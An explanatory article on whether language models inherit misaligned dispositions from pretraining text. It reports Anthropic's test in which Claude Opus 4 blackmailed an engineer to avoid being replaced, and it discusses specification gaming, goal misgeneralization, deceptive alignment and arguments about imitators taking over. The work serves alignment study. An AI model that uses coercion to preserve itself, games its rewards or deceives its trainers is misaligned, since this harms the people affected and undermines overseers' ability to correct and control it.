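# Misaligned dispositions inherited from pretraining data and simulated personas

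## How language models acquire dispositions, and two standard explanations of misalignment

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers first train it to predict text people have written, then train it to act as an assistant or to carry out tasks with software tools. Researchers call a trained model misaligned when it competently does things its developers did not intend, but they disagree about what causes this behavior.

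Take a test that Anthropic ran in 2025 on one of its own models, Claude Opus 4. The company gave the model the role of an assistant at a fictional firm and let it read emails that implied two things: a new AI system would soon replace it, and the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The scenario left the model no other way to stay in service, and it often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. (Later models do better: The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on Anthropic's evaluation for this kind of conduct.)

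There are several possible explanations for this behavior. Part of the model's training may have rewarded similar conduct through a loophole, which is usually called specification gaming. The training may instead have rewarded only good conduct, but the model learned a goal that fit the training tasks and went wrong in a new setting, which is called goal misgeneralization. Or the emails may have resembled the opening of a thriller about a cornered machine, and the model continued the story the way such stories usually go, which would be an example of an inherited disposition. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started from roughly these explanations when they looked for the cause at Anthropic. Understanding how a model could inherit a disposition requires looking at what each stage of training teaches it to do.

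### Pretraining and the log-loss

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Developers collect a huge corpus of web pages, books, scientific papers and program code, cut it into tokens (words or fragments of words), and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters so that the model would assign a slightly higher probability to the tokens that actually came next.

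The quantity that this process drives down is the log-loss, or cross-entropy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write it as

L(p̂) = E_{x∼p} [ −log p̂(x) ]

Here p is the distribution of text in the corpus, x is a passage drawn from it, and p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to that passage. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss is a sum with one term per token. The lower the probability the model gave a token, the more that token adds to the loss, from nothing at probability 1 to a large amount near probability 0.

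A toy example shows what this favours. Suppose that the corpus contains many passages with the words "The system received the order to shut down and", that the next word is "refused" in 70% of them and "complied" in 30%, and that no other word ever follows. Let q be the probability that the model gives to "refused". Its average loss on that word, in natural logarithms, is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

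The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when q = 0.7, which is exactly the share of refusals in the text. It is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 1.64 for a model that thinks refusal is unlikely (q = 0.1), and 1.39 for a model that is almost certain of refusal (q = 0.99). If the percentages were swapped, the best q would be 0.3. The formula does not take into account whether refusing was a good thing for the system to do.

Real models have far more context than half a sentence. Suppose three quarters of the passages come from thrillers, where the system refuses nine times out of ten, and one quarter from technical manuals, where it refuses one time in ten. The overall share of refusals is still 70%, but a model that can tell the two kinds of document apart, and predicts 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, reduces its loss from 0.61 to 0.33. A model therefore lowers its log-loss by working out what kind of document it is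 reading and who is acting, and predicting accordingly. A base model (one with pretraining but no post-training) will write a mutinous machine or an obedient one depending on the preceding text, and any other disposition it has is likewise conditional on context.

Real models cannot match the corpus exactly, since that would take far too much data, but they do tend to get the proportions right. Kalai and colleagues give a short argument for why. Consider all the outputs to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. If the model's total probability for that group differs from the group's real share of the corpus, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. The same logic applies to the faults of the corpus. Large corpora contain many factual errors, and Kalai and colleagues note that base models may reproduce them. They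 are discussing false statements, but the mathematics applies equally to common ways of behaving badly.

In the blackmail case, the corpus probably has no document containing those particular emails, so the model has to extrapolate from documents it treats as similar. The formula does not specify which documents those are.

### What the later stages change

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released a family of language models along with the data and intermediate versions from every stage, so anyone can check how much of the training each stage took up. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining added 100 billion, and a third stage, which let the models handle longer texts, added 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size. For the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, these three stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and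 post-training took about nine days. Other developers may divide their effort differently, and post-training could take up a much larger share at a company that invests heavily in reinforcement learning.

Midtraining is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses selected, higher-quality text. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes this and defines it broadly as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that mixes general text with more specialised material such as code, mathematics and instructions. The Olmo team included instructions and worked reasoning in this stage to prepare the model for post-training. A base model that has been through midtraining may therefore have learned from many examples of an assistant following instructions. Its behaviour does not purely reflect what people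 wrote on the web, which complicates any experiment that assumes it does.

Post-training covers everything after that and usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers assemble conversations in which an assistant replies as they would like it to, then train the model on them with the same log-loss as before, so only the text has changed. The model learns to produce the replies of this character, the Assistant. If every new conversation has the Assistant comply with a shutdown order, the best q for such conversations falls from 0.7 to 0. Many developers, including the Olmo team, follow this with preference tuning, which uses pairs of replies to the same request and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one.

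Reinforcement learning uses no reference text. The model writes its own answers or takes its own actions, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The grader may be a person, a second model trained on people's judgements, or a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Training now aims to maximize expected reward. With a reward of 1 for complying and 0 for refusing, the expected reward in the toy example is 1 − q, which is highest at q = 0 even if the machine refuses in every story ever written. OpenAI's measurements of its model GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, reflect this change of objective. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence matched its accuracy well, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

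Reinforcement learning may not simply overwrite what a model learned in pretraining, because it can strengthen only behavior that the model sometimes tries, and pretraining strongly influences what the model tries. More important for the blackmail case, rewards and demonstrations act directly only on the situations that developers thought to include. A model that has learned to accept shutdown in a chat window may not accept it while running a company's email. How far such training generalizes is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about inherited dispositions is about the answer.

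### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that its designers did not want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collected around sixty examples. The best known is a boat race in the video game CoastRunners, from OpenAI's *faulty reward functions*. The designers wanted the boat to finish the course quickly, but the reward came from hitting green blocks along the way, so the agent learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. The fault was in the reward rather than the learning algorithm, which worked correctly.

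Language models face objectives with the same flaw. Most of the tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues observe that guessing is therefore always the better policy. A guess at a stranger's birthday has about one chance in 365 of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. A developer who optimises for such tests will get a model that bluffs. If the blackmail had this kind of origin, then some of Claude's training tasks rewarded manipulation or coercion.

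Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave the only reward, and in training it was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not teach the agent to prefer one to the other. The agent did far better when the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels.

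Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, broadened the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They define goal misgeneralization as occurring when a model in a new setting can still do what its designers intended, but behaves in a way that fits a different goal. The definition does not require the model to represent that goal internally or have anything like a desire for it. In one of their cases, the language model Gopher was given ten example dialogues about arithmetic. Each involved two unknown quantities, and the computer asked the user for their values before answering. Gopher learned to ask the user a question first, so when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?"

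If this explanation applies to the blackmail, training rewarded the right things, but the model learned a goal that was only close to the intended one. That goal might be to complete the assignment, which didn't conflict with good conduct until the model read in the emails that it would be replaced. The remedy also differs from the one for specification gaming, which is to fix the reward. Langosco and colleagues left the reward unchanged and made the training situations more varied.

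### Inherited dispositions

An inherited disposition is a tendency that a model learns from behavior shown or described in its pretraining text. It can arise without a faulty reward or wrong generalization from a correct one, because minimizing log-loss in pretraining makes the behavior probable in certain contexts before any reward is given.

The claim that a model inherited a tendency to blackmail is that it took from its pretraining text some inclination to act this way, so that different text would have produced different conduct under the same post-training. This is a stronger claim than that the model learned about blackmail from the text. Claude Opus 4 certainly learned from its corpus what blackmail is, how a threatening email reads and why an affair gives somebody leverage, but a model that took up blackmail purely because it was advantageous would use the same knowledge. A model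 can inherit good tendencies just as easily, since the corpus is also full of people who answer questions patiently.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment prior as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws from when prompted to act as a particular persona. A persona is a character that the model can simulate, whether human, fictional or artificial. In the toy example, the alignment prior of "the system" is the 70–30 split between refusing and complying. The paper uses the term self-fulfilling misalignment only for the narrower case in which depictions of misaligned AI in the training data make the model less aligned.

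That case is narrower because a model has several kinds of conduct to copy from, and they are easy to run together.

The most abundant source is ordinary human conduct. People threaten, flatter, cut corners and lie to keep their jobs, and they write about it in novels, court reports and forum posts. A model could have learned blackmail from this material even if none of it was about computers. Some evidence points to text about villains in particular. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) deals with models that become broadly malicious after training on a narrow kind of bad example. It traces the internal features that drive the change to documents about villainous characters, domination and harmful agency. The link is indirect because the documents came from an open corpus that stood in for the models' real pretraining data, which their developers have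 not disclosed.

Text about fictional machines makes up a much smaller body of writing, but it is especially relevant to a model that has learned to call itself an AI, because the model can draw on it to predict what "an AI" does next. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, for example, the ship's computer HAL 9000 kills most of the crew and resists disconnection. Non-fiction about imaginary machines counts too. Tice and colleagues point out that the technical literature on AI safety describes scheming and deceptive systems at length. If a model copies the machines in these texts, its conduct should depend on whether the prompt casts it as a machine, which would not be expected if it copied human conduct.

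Records of real AI systems are the newest kind, and their number grows as people publish more model output. In one unusually clear case, the pretraining data for Claude Opus 4 included about 150,000 published transcripts from an earlier Anthropic experiment, in which researchers had given a Claude model a made-up account of its training. The transcripts were missing the instructions that set up this fiction. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes reasoned as though it had orders to protect the interests of Jones Foods, a chicken producer in the experiment. Anthropic traced this behaviour to the transcripts, trained most of it away, and judged it very unlikely that the transcripts had affected the model's behaviour more broadly.

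### The positions in dispute

Tice and colleagues hold that what the pretraining corpus says about AI shifts a model's behavior, and that part of this shift survives post-training. They reject the assumption, which they attribute to much alignment work, that pretraining produces a capable but fairly neutral system and post-training gives it its values. The simulator view treats a language model as a predictor that simulates characters and has no goals of its own, so a threat in its output is attributed to the character who makes it. The persona selection model adds that post-training selects one of those characters, the Assistant, and refines it. Some researchers disagree with both views and expect the goals that matter to come from reinforcement learning, with the corpus having less influence as developers do more of this training. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail largely to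 the pretraining prior, which the safety training of the time had not displaced in that kind of situation. Researchers also disagree about whether inheritance is a separate source of misalignment or a form of goal misgeneralization that originates in a story.

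## The debate before language models over copying human faults

In the 2010s, researchers who worried about powerful AI mostly discussed copying people as a way to prevent misalignment. The danger they had in mind was an agent that maximizes a written goal. Nobody knew how to write down everything people care about, and a capable agent would exploit whatever the goal left out, as in specification gaming. A system that only does what a person would do seems to avoid this, because it picks up the person's values along with the behavior. The counterargument that it also picks up the person's faults came up mainly in blog posts and comment threads responding to these proposals.

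Imitation learning means training a system to act as a demonstrator, usually a human, would. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, argued in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that much of machine learning already worked this way. For example, object-recognition systems copy the people who labelled the images, and translation systems copy translators.

### Copying conduct and copying judgment

In *Against mimicry*, on the website Arbital, Christiano describes a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in its situation and then does that. A person is never in a machine's situation, so he suggests imagining that the user operates the machine by remote control. The user will know things the machine doesn't, but the machine can still make its best prediction from its own sensor readings.

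The copycat is appealing because it rules out most catastrophes in a way that is easy to understand. Christiano writes that it won't plot to take over the world unless the user would do so in its position. He says little about this exception, but much of the later debate is about it.

Another of his proposals copies a person's judgment instead. *Approval directed agents*, also on Arbital, describes an agent, Arthur, with an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. This could filter out some vices, since a person who cuts corners when tired may still disapprove of doing so when given hours to think.

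However, Arthur's search for high ratings can also turn up actions that Hugh rates highly only because he misunderstands them. A plain copy of Hugh would seldom think of these actions. Christiano proposes that Arthur also use Hugh's approval to choose the steps of his own reasoning. Arthur would then not look for Hugh's mistakes, because Hugh would not approve of the search.

Hugh also has to rate actions carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur will drive across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. Hugh should rate crossing a bridge that collapses very low, and penalize too much caution only slightly.

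Christiano expected this kind of system to fail gracefully. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur would do sloppy work and people would soon notice, whereas an agent with the wrong goal would have a reason to hide the problem. This is less reassuring about dishonesty than about laziness, because Christiano acknowledges that people might not notice the mistake if Hugh deliberately approved of concealing it.

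### The limit of human ability

An AI that imitates a person can do only what the person can do, and people often want machines for tasks they do badly themselves. Christiano noted that robots already performed tasks that a human steering them by hand would find very difficult. His solution was to imitate a person assisted by an AI. One AI handles the robot's basic movements, a person uses it to carry out a complex task, and a second AI learns to imitate the two together.

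An approval-directed agent, Arthur, is limited by the abilities of either himself or his human overseer, Hugh, whichever is weaker, because Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both. In chess, he would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. But Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, so Arthur can predict what Hugh would say if he had far more time, powerful computers and many assistants. Hugh could also rate the small steps in Arthur's search for a move, not just the move itself.

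In *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), Michael Cohen, another safety researcher, proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and other files, recording what they type, and training a program to respond as they would. Developers could then run many copies of the program at much faster than human speed. Cohen asked whether enough copies could police the world and stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. He was fairly sure that seven billion, roughly one per person, would be enough, and thought a thousand might be.

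Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had long written about AI risk, doubted in the comments that such copies could compete with agents trained by reward. In phishing, for example, an attacker tricks somebody into giving access to a computer. A copy has to predict what a human attacker would guess about the victim, while an agent trained by reward can model the victim directly. Cohen agreed that the agent trained by reward would be much better at this. He thought it mattered more whether a careful team with extra computing power could get its copies working before a reckless team built something that could take over the world.

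### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked for a compromise between copying a person and maximizing a goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her proposal, the quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a distribution γ over actions, such as the probability that a human would take each one. The designers rank the actions by expected utility, using an imperfect measure of utility. The quantilizer then picks an action at random from the top fraction q of γ. At q = 1 it imitates the human, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

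MIRI's example of the danger is a maximizer told to win money on the stock market, which might crash the market in the process. People hardly ever do that, so γ gives such actions very little probability, and the quantilizer can raise this only so far. Inside the top slice, every action becomes 1/q times as likely as before, because the probabilities in the slice must add up to 1. Outside the slice, the probability falls to zero. Writing Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, this gives

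Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Let c(a) be the harm that an action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives Taylor's bound on the expected harm:

E_Q[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_γ[c]

Suppose that people take a catastrophic action in one decision out of a million, and that q = 0.01. The quantilizer then takes a catastrophic action in at most one decision out of ten thousand. It reaches that rate only if all the catastrophic actions rank in the top 1%, so the bound holds however badly the designers chose their measure of utility, and even if they don't know which actions are catastrophic. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that keep expected harm within this limit.

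The risk is one in ten thousand for a single decision, and the total risk grows with each decision. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophic action if the decisions are independent and the quantilizer is as bad as the bound allows.

| Number of decisions | Human, or perfect copy | Quantilizer with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
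| 100,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |

A person who makes ten such decisions a day needs almost three years to make 10,000 of them, while a thousand copies working at the same pace need one day. Even if the copies imitate the person perfectly, they will take a catastrophic action about once every hundred days, compared with about once every 270 years for the person alone. The copies also share their weaknesses, so the same trick might fool all of them, which would be unlikely with a thousand different people.

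The bound gets much weaker if the quantilizer chooses one step at a time and the harm takes several steps. Suppose a fraud has three steps, and a person takes each independently with a probability of one in a thousand. The person completes the fraud one time in a billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take each step with a probability of one in ten, and so complete the fraud one time in a thousand, which is a million times as often. For n steps the factor is (1/q)ⁿ. The designers can restore the original bound by ranking whole plans instead of single steps, but then the system selects only once per plan, which makes it less useful. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

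Quantilizing protects people well against things that humans almost never do, but it can make a common human fault constant. Suppose salespeople mislead the customer in 1% of their conversations, and that doing so increases sales. If the designers rank conversations by sales, the top 1% could consist entirely of misleading ones, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then mislead every customer. The bound allows this, since 1% multiplied by 100 is 100%. MIRI stresses that the method depends heavily on the choice of γ.

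### Errors in the copy

Christiano eventually judged pure mimicry to be seriously flawed, but his concern was inexact copying rather than human vices. He thought a machine with different abilities from ours could not copy us exactly, and that the result might be useless or harmful.

*Against mimicry* gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds in 95% of trials and knocks the pile over in the rest. The robot takes ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does. Because the person never stacks slowly, the robot's best imitation by many natural measures is to knock the pile over every time.

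The log-loss used in pretraining leads to the same result. The robot can't copy the person's quick stacking, so it can reduce the loss only on the trials where the person fails. That loss is lowest when the robot always fails, even though the person fails only 5% of the time.

Cohen replied in 2019 that this happens when the imitator has too few examples or predicts badly. Given enough data, he argued, it will learn every human behavior it is able to learn. He added that wanting the robot to stack the blocks in its own way amounts to wishing for a safe general AI, which would be better than imitation if anyone knew how to build one. Christiano's fallback was to return to maximization, for instance by having a person score how well each action reproduces the intended behavior and training the system to get a high score. He called this sensible but still wanted to repair direct imitation, since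 maximization has its own problems.

Wei Dai worried that dangerous agents would come before safe copies of people because they would probably be easier to build. A safe copy has to reproduce human values accurately, but an agent trained by reward can be dangerous even if it captures them only roughly. Cohen answered that moderate errors in the copy's values would not be disastrous, since a copy with no regard for human life would be extremely inaccurate. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger warned of a different error, in which the imitator learns to plan as people do but without their limits. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject that argument and five others.

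### Faults in the original

Wei Dai also doubted that people are safe enough to copy, in two December 2018 posts listed in LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* index. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data and on inputs designed to fool them, and Wei Dai saw no reason to expect human values to differ. AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, and their values might then give more or less random answers. It could also offer temptations that are very hard to resist, or wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments.

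Some of this could happen by accident, even with an AI that is trying to help. Wei Dai also expected people to use AI to manipulate each other's values on purpose, and thought the attackers would have the advantage. It is easy to check whether a target has adopted the intended view, so an AI can learn to manipulate people by trial and error. It is much harder to teach an AI to tell manipulation from useful discussion.

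In the comments on one of these posts, Wei Dai described having once thought that people mostly behave well but have bugs that show up in rare cases. Dai had since come to think that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, with a lot of bad behavior all around it.

One commenter agreed that people's quick moral intuitions would fail in unfamiliar circumstances, but thought explicit reasoning might hold up better, since people can notice when something is strange and stop to think. Wei Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but thought this would fail under stronger pressure than humans can apply, and cited Nazism and cults as cases where even human pressure was enough. Another commenter thought reasoning was more dangerous than intuition, because a grand theory can imply that mass killing is right when a person feels that it is wrong.

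These posts are mainly about the people who use and supervise AI, but the argument also applies to copies of them. In the thread under *Just Imitate Humans?*, the commenter shminux argued that humans are reasonably benign as long as they don't have much more power than others, and that groups who gain power often turn against everyone else. If developers copied people while they were harmless and then gave the copies enormous computing power, shminux expected the copies to become a clique hostile to actual humans. Wei Dai shared this concern and asked Cohen whether copies in charge of other copies might develop ambitions to take over the world.

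Cohen didn't deny that a good copy would have human failings, but he considered them a minor problem compared with the usual fears about AI. He suggested asking what the real people would do if they were called in to choose the next action. If they were well-adjusted, he didn't think everyone would end up dead, however strange the situation became. In one version of his design, the program does hand control back to the household whenever it expects to learn a lot from their response, usually in an unfamiliar situation.

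The household can't demonstrate every situation, though. A copy that manages other copies may work out that it is a copy too, and Wei Dai pointed out that a real human in that position might panic. On the problem of ambition, Cohen answered that the operators would control all the rewards and punishments. They could watch everything the copies did and use a little computing time to make them happy, a situation he called "a dictator's dream". He also thought history shows that people can maintain power over large numbers of other people. Wei Dai replied that nobody has found a very robust way to do this, and that holding so much power could corrupt the operators.

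Neither of them had any experiments to cite. Cohen's argument depends heavily on who the demonstrators are, and he wanted happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. Developers who pretrain on web text have far less choice, because the demonstrators are whoever wrote the text, including novelists inventing villains. Even if Cohen was right about his household, his conclusion wouldn't automatically apply to a language model.

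### Knowledge of people as a hazard

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave different reasons for caution in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They used "human model" to mean anything a system learns about what people want or approve of, or about how people think and act, so the term includes imitation. They were worried about what a system could do with an accurate picture of human beings, rather than that it would pick up human vices.

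Their main argument is that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI has learned what people approve of. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system, and the design looks good to reviewers. If the AI knows a lot about transit and little about people, the design probably looks good because it is good. If the AI has also learned what people approve of, it may have found a design that only looks good. They compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, which makes the student's score a worse measure of what the student knows.

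They also thought that knowledge of people makes software bugs more dangerous. If a bug flipped the sign of an AI's learned human values, the AI would pursue what people most want to avoid, while the same bug in an AI that solves puzzles would do less harm. An AI that knows how people think can also manipulate them more easily, and other parties could threaten an AI that cares about human values to extract concessions. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, or might contain something that acts as an independent agent, though they considered the added risk of misaligned agents small.

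Kumar and Garrabrant raised several objections to their own position. It is hard to tell a machine what you want without letting it learn about people, and even an abstract puzzle carries some information about its designer. Another objection, which Garrabrant discussed with the researcher Rohin Shah in 2021, is that the thinking of such a system would be hard for people to supervise, because the system would probably learn about its supervisors.

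They called for more work on doing without human models and for steering research away from systems that develop them by default, but not for a ban. As an example, they said that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world seems much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people, and companies went on to train large language models on such text.

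## Could an imitator become more dangerous than the people it copies?

In a November 2025 paper in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator would probably not wipe out humanity. No human has ever gained total control over everyone else, and very few would let the species die out if they had it. A system that took over the world and then allowed extinction would be a terrible imitation of a human on both counts. Training penalizes differences between the copy and the original, so a highly advanced imitator shouldn't have such large ones. They write that anyone who expects the opposite needs a very careful argument, and they reject six attempts at one.

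A preprint had already drawn objections in 2024 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Matthew Barnett, who agreed with Cohen and Hutter's conclusion but not their reasoning, pointed out that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so history doesn't show what people would do if they could. Vasco Grilo answered that most people lose interest in more power long before that point. He argued that someone who receives $10 million would rather invest it safely than gamble on reaching $10 trillion. Barnett said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance. Geoffrey Miller objected that some people want humanity to end, and a system could imitate them.

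Barnett seems to be right, so the argument rests only on the premise that few people would accept extinction. That may be true of people on average, but a language model copies whichever person the context calls for. The conclusion also covers only extinction. People have committed fraud, blackmail and tyranny, so a system could do any of these and still be an excellent imitation. Barnett thought imitators were probably safe because they would not become enormously powerful, but considered weakness a poor guarantee of safety in the long run.

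### An agent inside the predictor

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, still "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to choose what to learn and which lines of reasoning to follow. He was replying to people who kept telling him that an oracle would need no goals. People overlook such goals because glancing at a watch to tell someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing one.

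Cohen and Hutter apply the argument to imitators. Some part of the imitator must choose what to attend to, with the goal of predicting people accurately. Control over the world's resources helps with almost any goal, so this part would try to gain that control.

They dispute the last step. An agent chooses actions using a model of their consequences. So far, the only visible effect of this internal agent's actions has been to change a calculation that ends when the prediction comes out. The simplest model that fits this experience covers only that calculation. The agent must know a lot about Earth to predict the people on it, but that knowledge doesn't include how Earth would change if the agent chose differently. To learn that, it would have to add machinery linking its options to a particular computer on Earth, and nothing in its experience gives it a reason to do so. The reply is convincing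 for a program that only ever predicts recorded text.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, describes an inner optimizer that models its own training process and behaves well to avoid being changed by it, then pursues its own goal after deployment. The paper calls this deceptive alignment. Its examples come from reinforcement learning, but Hubinger holds that the idea applies to any kind of machine learning, so Cohen and Hutter wrote out an imitation version, in which the network contains both a simulated human and an agent, and the agent passes on the simulated human's answers during training.

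Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent has no reason to believe in a world that continues after its parameters are next adjusted. They also doubt that it could protect itself from training. Its only job is to approve the simulated human's answer every time, and "a rock could do that". Training should therefore replace the agent with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. They compare this to a network that learns to recognize pictures and musicians, then slowly loses its ability to recognize musicians once its training includes only pictures.

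They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and that it depends on how the network is built. Suppose the agent's approval is a number g between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the simulated human's answer reaches the output, and the network computes g with the S-shaped function common in machine learning. The correction that reaches the agent by this route is then proportional to g(1 − g). This is 0.25 at g = 0.5 but only 0.00001 at g = 0.99999, so training would barely change an agent that almost always approves. Cohen and Hutter have a stronger argument about whether the agent would appear at all, since the agent doesn't improve the predictions.

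### Hypotheses that contain schemers

Christiano's argument in a 2016 blog post is about an idealized predictor that considers every possible computer program. It gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight, and it keeps the programs that reproduce its data so far.

Some of these programs simulate a whole universe with simple laws in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants might realize that someone could be using their universe to make predictions. They could then output data that matches what the predictor has seen, wait until the predictor relies on them, and then introduce a well-timed error that serves their ends. Christiano thought such programs might have more than a millionth or a billionth of the total weight, which he considered absurdly high. He claims only that the argument may be correct for the AI systems people will actually build.

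Cohen and Hutter answer that the inhabitants would have to pick our world out of all the worlds worth manipulating, and then the exact place the data comes from. A program could make the same choices without simulating any inhabitants, and should therefore be shorter. If simulating the inhabitants adds 50 bits, the program without them gets about a quadrillion times as much weight. Cohen and Hutter add that if the inhabitants made the explanation simpler, we should also believe that a demon is feeding us our own experiences.

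This isn't decisive, because the supposedly shorter program has to specify which worlds are worth manipulating, while the inhabitants can work that out themselves. Christiano thinks very few bits may be enough to describe a universe that produces such beings. Neither side has shown which program is shorter. The question matters little for language models, since no real network can simulate a universe to guess the next word, and the bad behavior would come from that universe's inhabitants rather than from the people whose text the model learned to predict.

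### Planning without human limits

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger argues that because people's decisions come from planning, a flexible learner that prefers simple explanations should learn roughly how people plan, instead of memorizing a long table of what they did. It probably won't learn the process exactly. For example, a person might plan only so far ahead, or care about outcomes only up to some limit, while the copy plans without these bounds. Such a copy might always have a use for more resources and security.

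A commenter suggested training a second system to tell the copy from the original as a safeguard. If the human never seizes the laboratory by force, that system should easily spot a copy that does. Krueger replied that he didn't expect anyone to achieve indistinguishable copies in time, and was worried about the imperfect ones people might build in the coming decades. He also said that the original needn't be human, since any process that plans over a long horizon raises the same problem. Another commenter asked whether he meant that inner optimizers are especially likely to arise in imitation learning. He was unsure at first, but later added that readers could basically take the post that way.

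Krueger also had doubts, because the copy's mistakes might be fairly harmless and designers might be able to choose a type of model that can't plan.

Cohen and Hutter respond to a bolder version of the worry, in which the learner comes to model people as acting optimally because "do this optimally" is often a simpler idea than "do this as a human would". They point out that nobody has ever behaved optimally in the relevant sense. Even someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper doesn't first take over the world to make sure the paper turns out well. A predictor also has to fit all its data at once, and it would be oddly complicated to suppose that people act like people in most situations and like perfect planners in a few. If a small change to the model would fit the data better, training will tend to make that change.

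A rough calculation suggests that this reply is strong. Suppose the unlimited planner takes 100 fewer bits to describe than the human one, and that people facing a certain kind of decision grab more power 5% of the time, while the unlimited planner would do so 95% of the time. Each such decision in the data then favors the human planner by 3.8 bits on average, so about 26 of them cancel the unlimited planner's 100-bit advantage. Web text contains many such decisions, including those of people who turn down promotions, sell their businesses or retire.

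But a decision counts as evidence only if the two planners would choose differently. Suppose a person looks five years ahead and the copy looks fifty. If both would have made every decision in the corpus the same way, the copy gets the same loss as if it looked only five years ahead, so training can't correct it. Nobody in the corpus has had a real chance to gain permanent control over everyone, so the corpus contains no direct evidence of what people would do with one. CoinRun had the same problem, because the reward never distinguished reaching the coin from running to the right. Cohen and Hutter have a good answer to the worry about a perfect planner, but it doesn't resolve Krueger's original worry about a planner with slightly wrong limits.

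### Simulated reasoning and superhuman prediction

In January 2023, Yudkowsky argued on Twitter that a system that can simulate a person doing mathematics must contain the ability to do mathematics. The same applies to means-end reasoning, or working out what steps lead to a goal. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument, this reasoning would then lead to the conclusion that gaining control over humans is the best way to reach its goal.

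They reply that human means-end reasoning is fairly good but a bit lazy, and that an imitator needs only this kind. They also distinguish making a plan from carrying it out. Inside the imitator, a plan is only a set of values in memory. If the simulated person works out how to get some computers manufactured by sending emails and making payments, no computers appear unless something carries out those steps.

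Cohen and Hutter are right that a simulated schemer can't escape the simulation just by reasoning well, but it may not need to escape to do harm. The imitator outputs whatever the simulated person would do next, so if that person is a blackmailer and the output goes to a mail server, the victim gets a real threat. The imitator is then about as dangerous as the blackmailer, and would need abilities the blackmailer lacks to be more dangerous.

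Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that training pushes GPTs, OpenAI's series of language models, toward abilities beyond those of the people they imitate. Suppose a web page lists products of two ten-digit primes, each followed by its two factors. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but the model sees the product first and has to find the factors. A model that guesses evenly among the roughly 400 million ten-digit primes has a loss of about 19.8 on the first factor, while a model that can factor the product has a loss near zero. Similarly, scientists can write the results section of a paper by running the experiment and recording what happened, while the model has to predict the results. Some text also took people hours to write, and the model has to predict it in far fewer steps.

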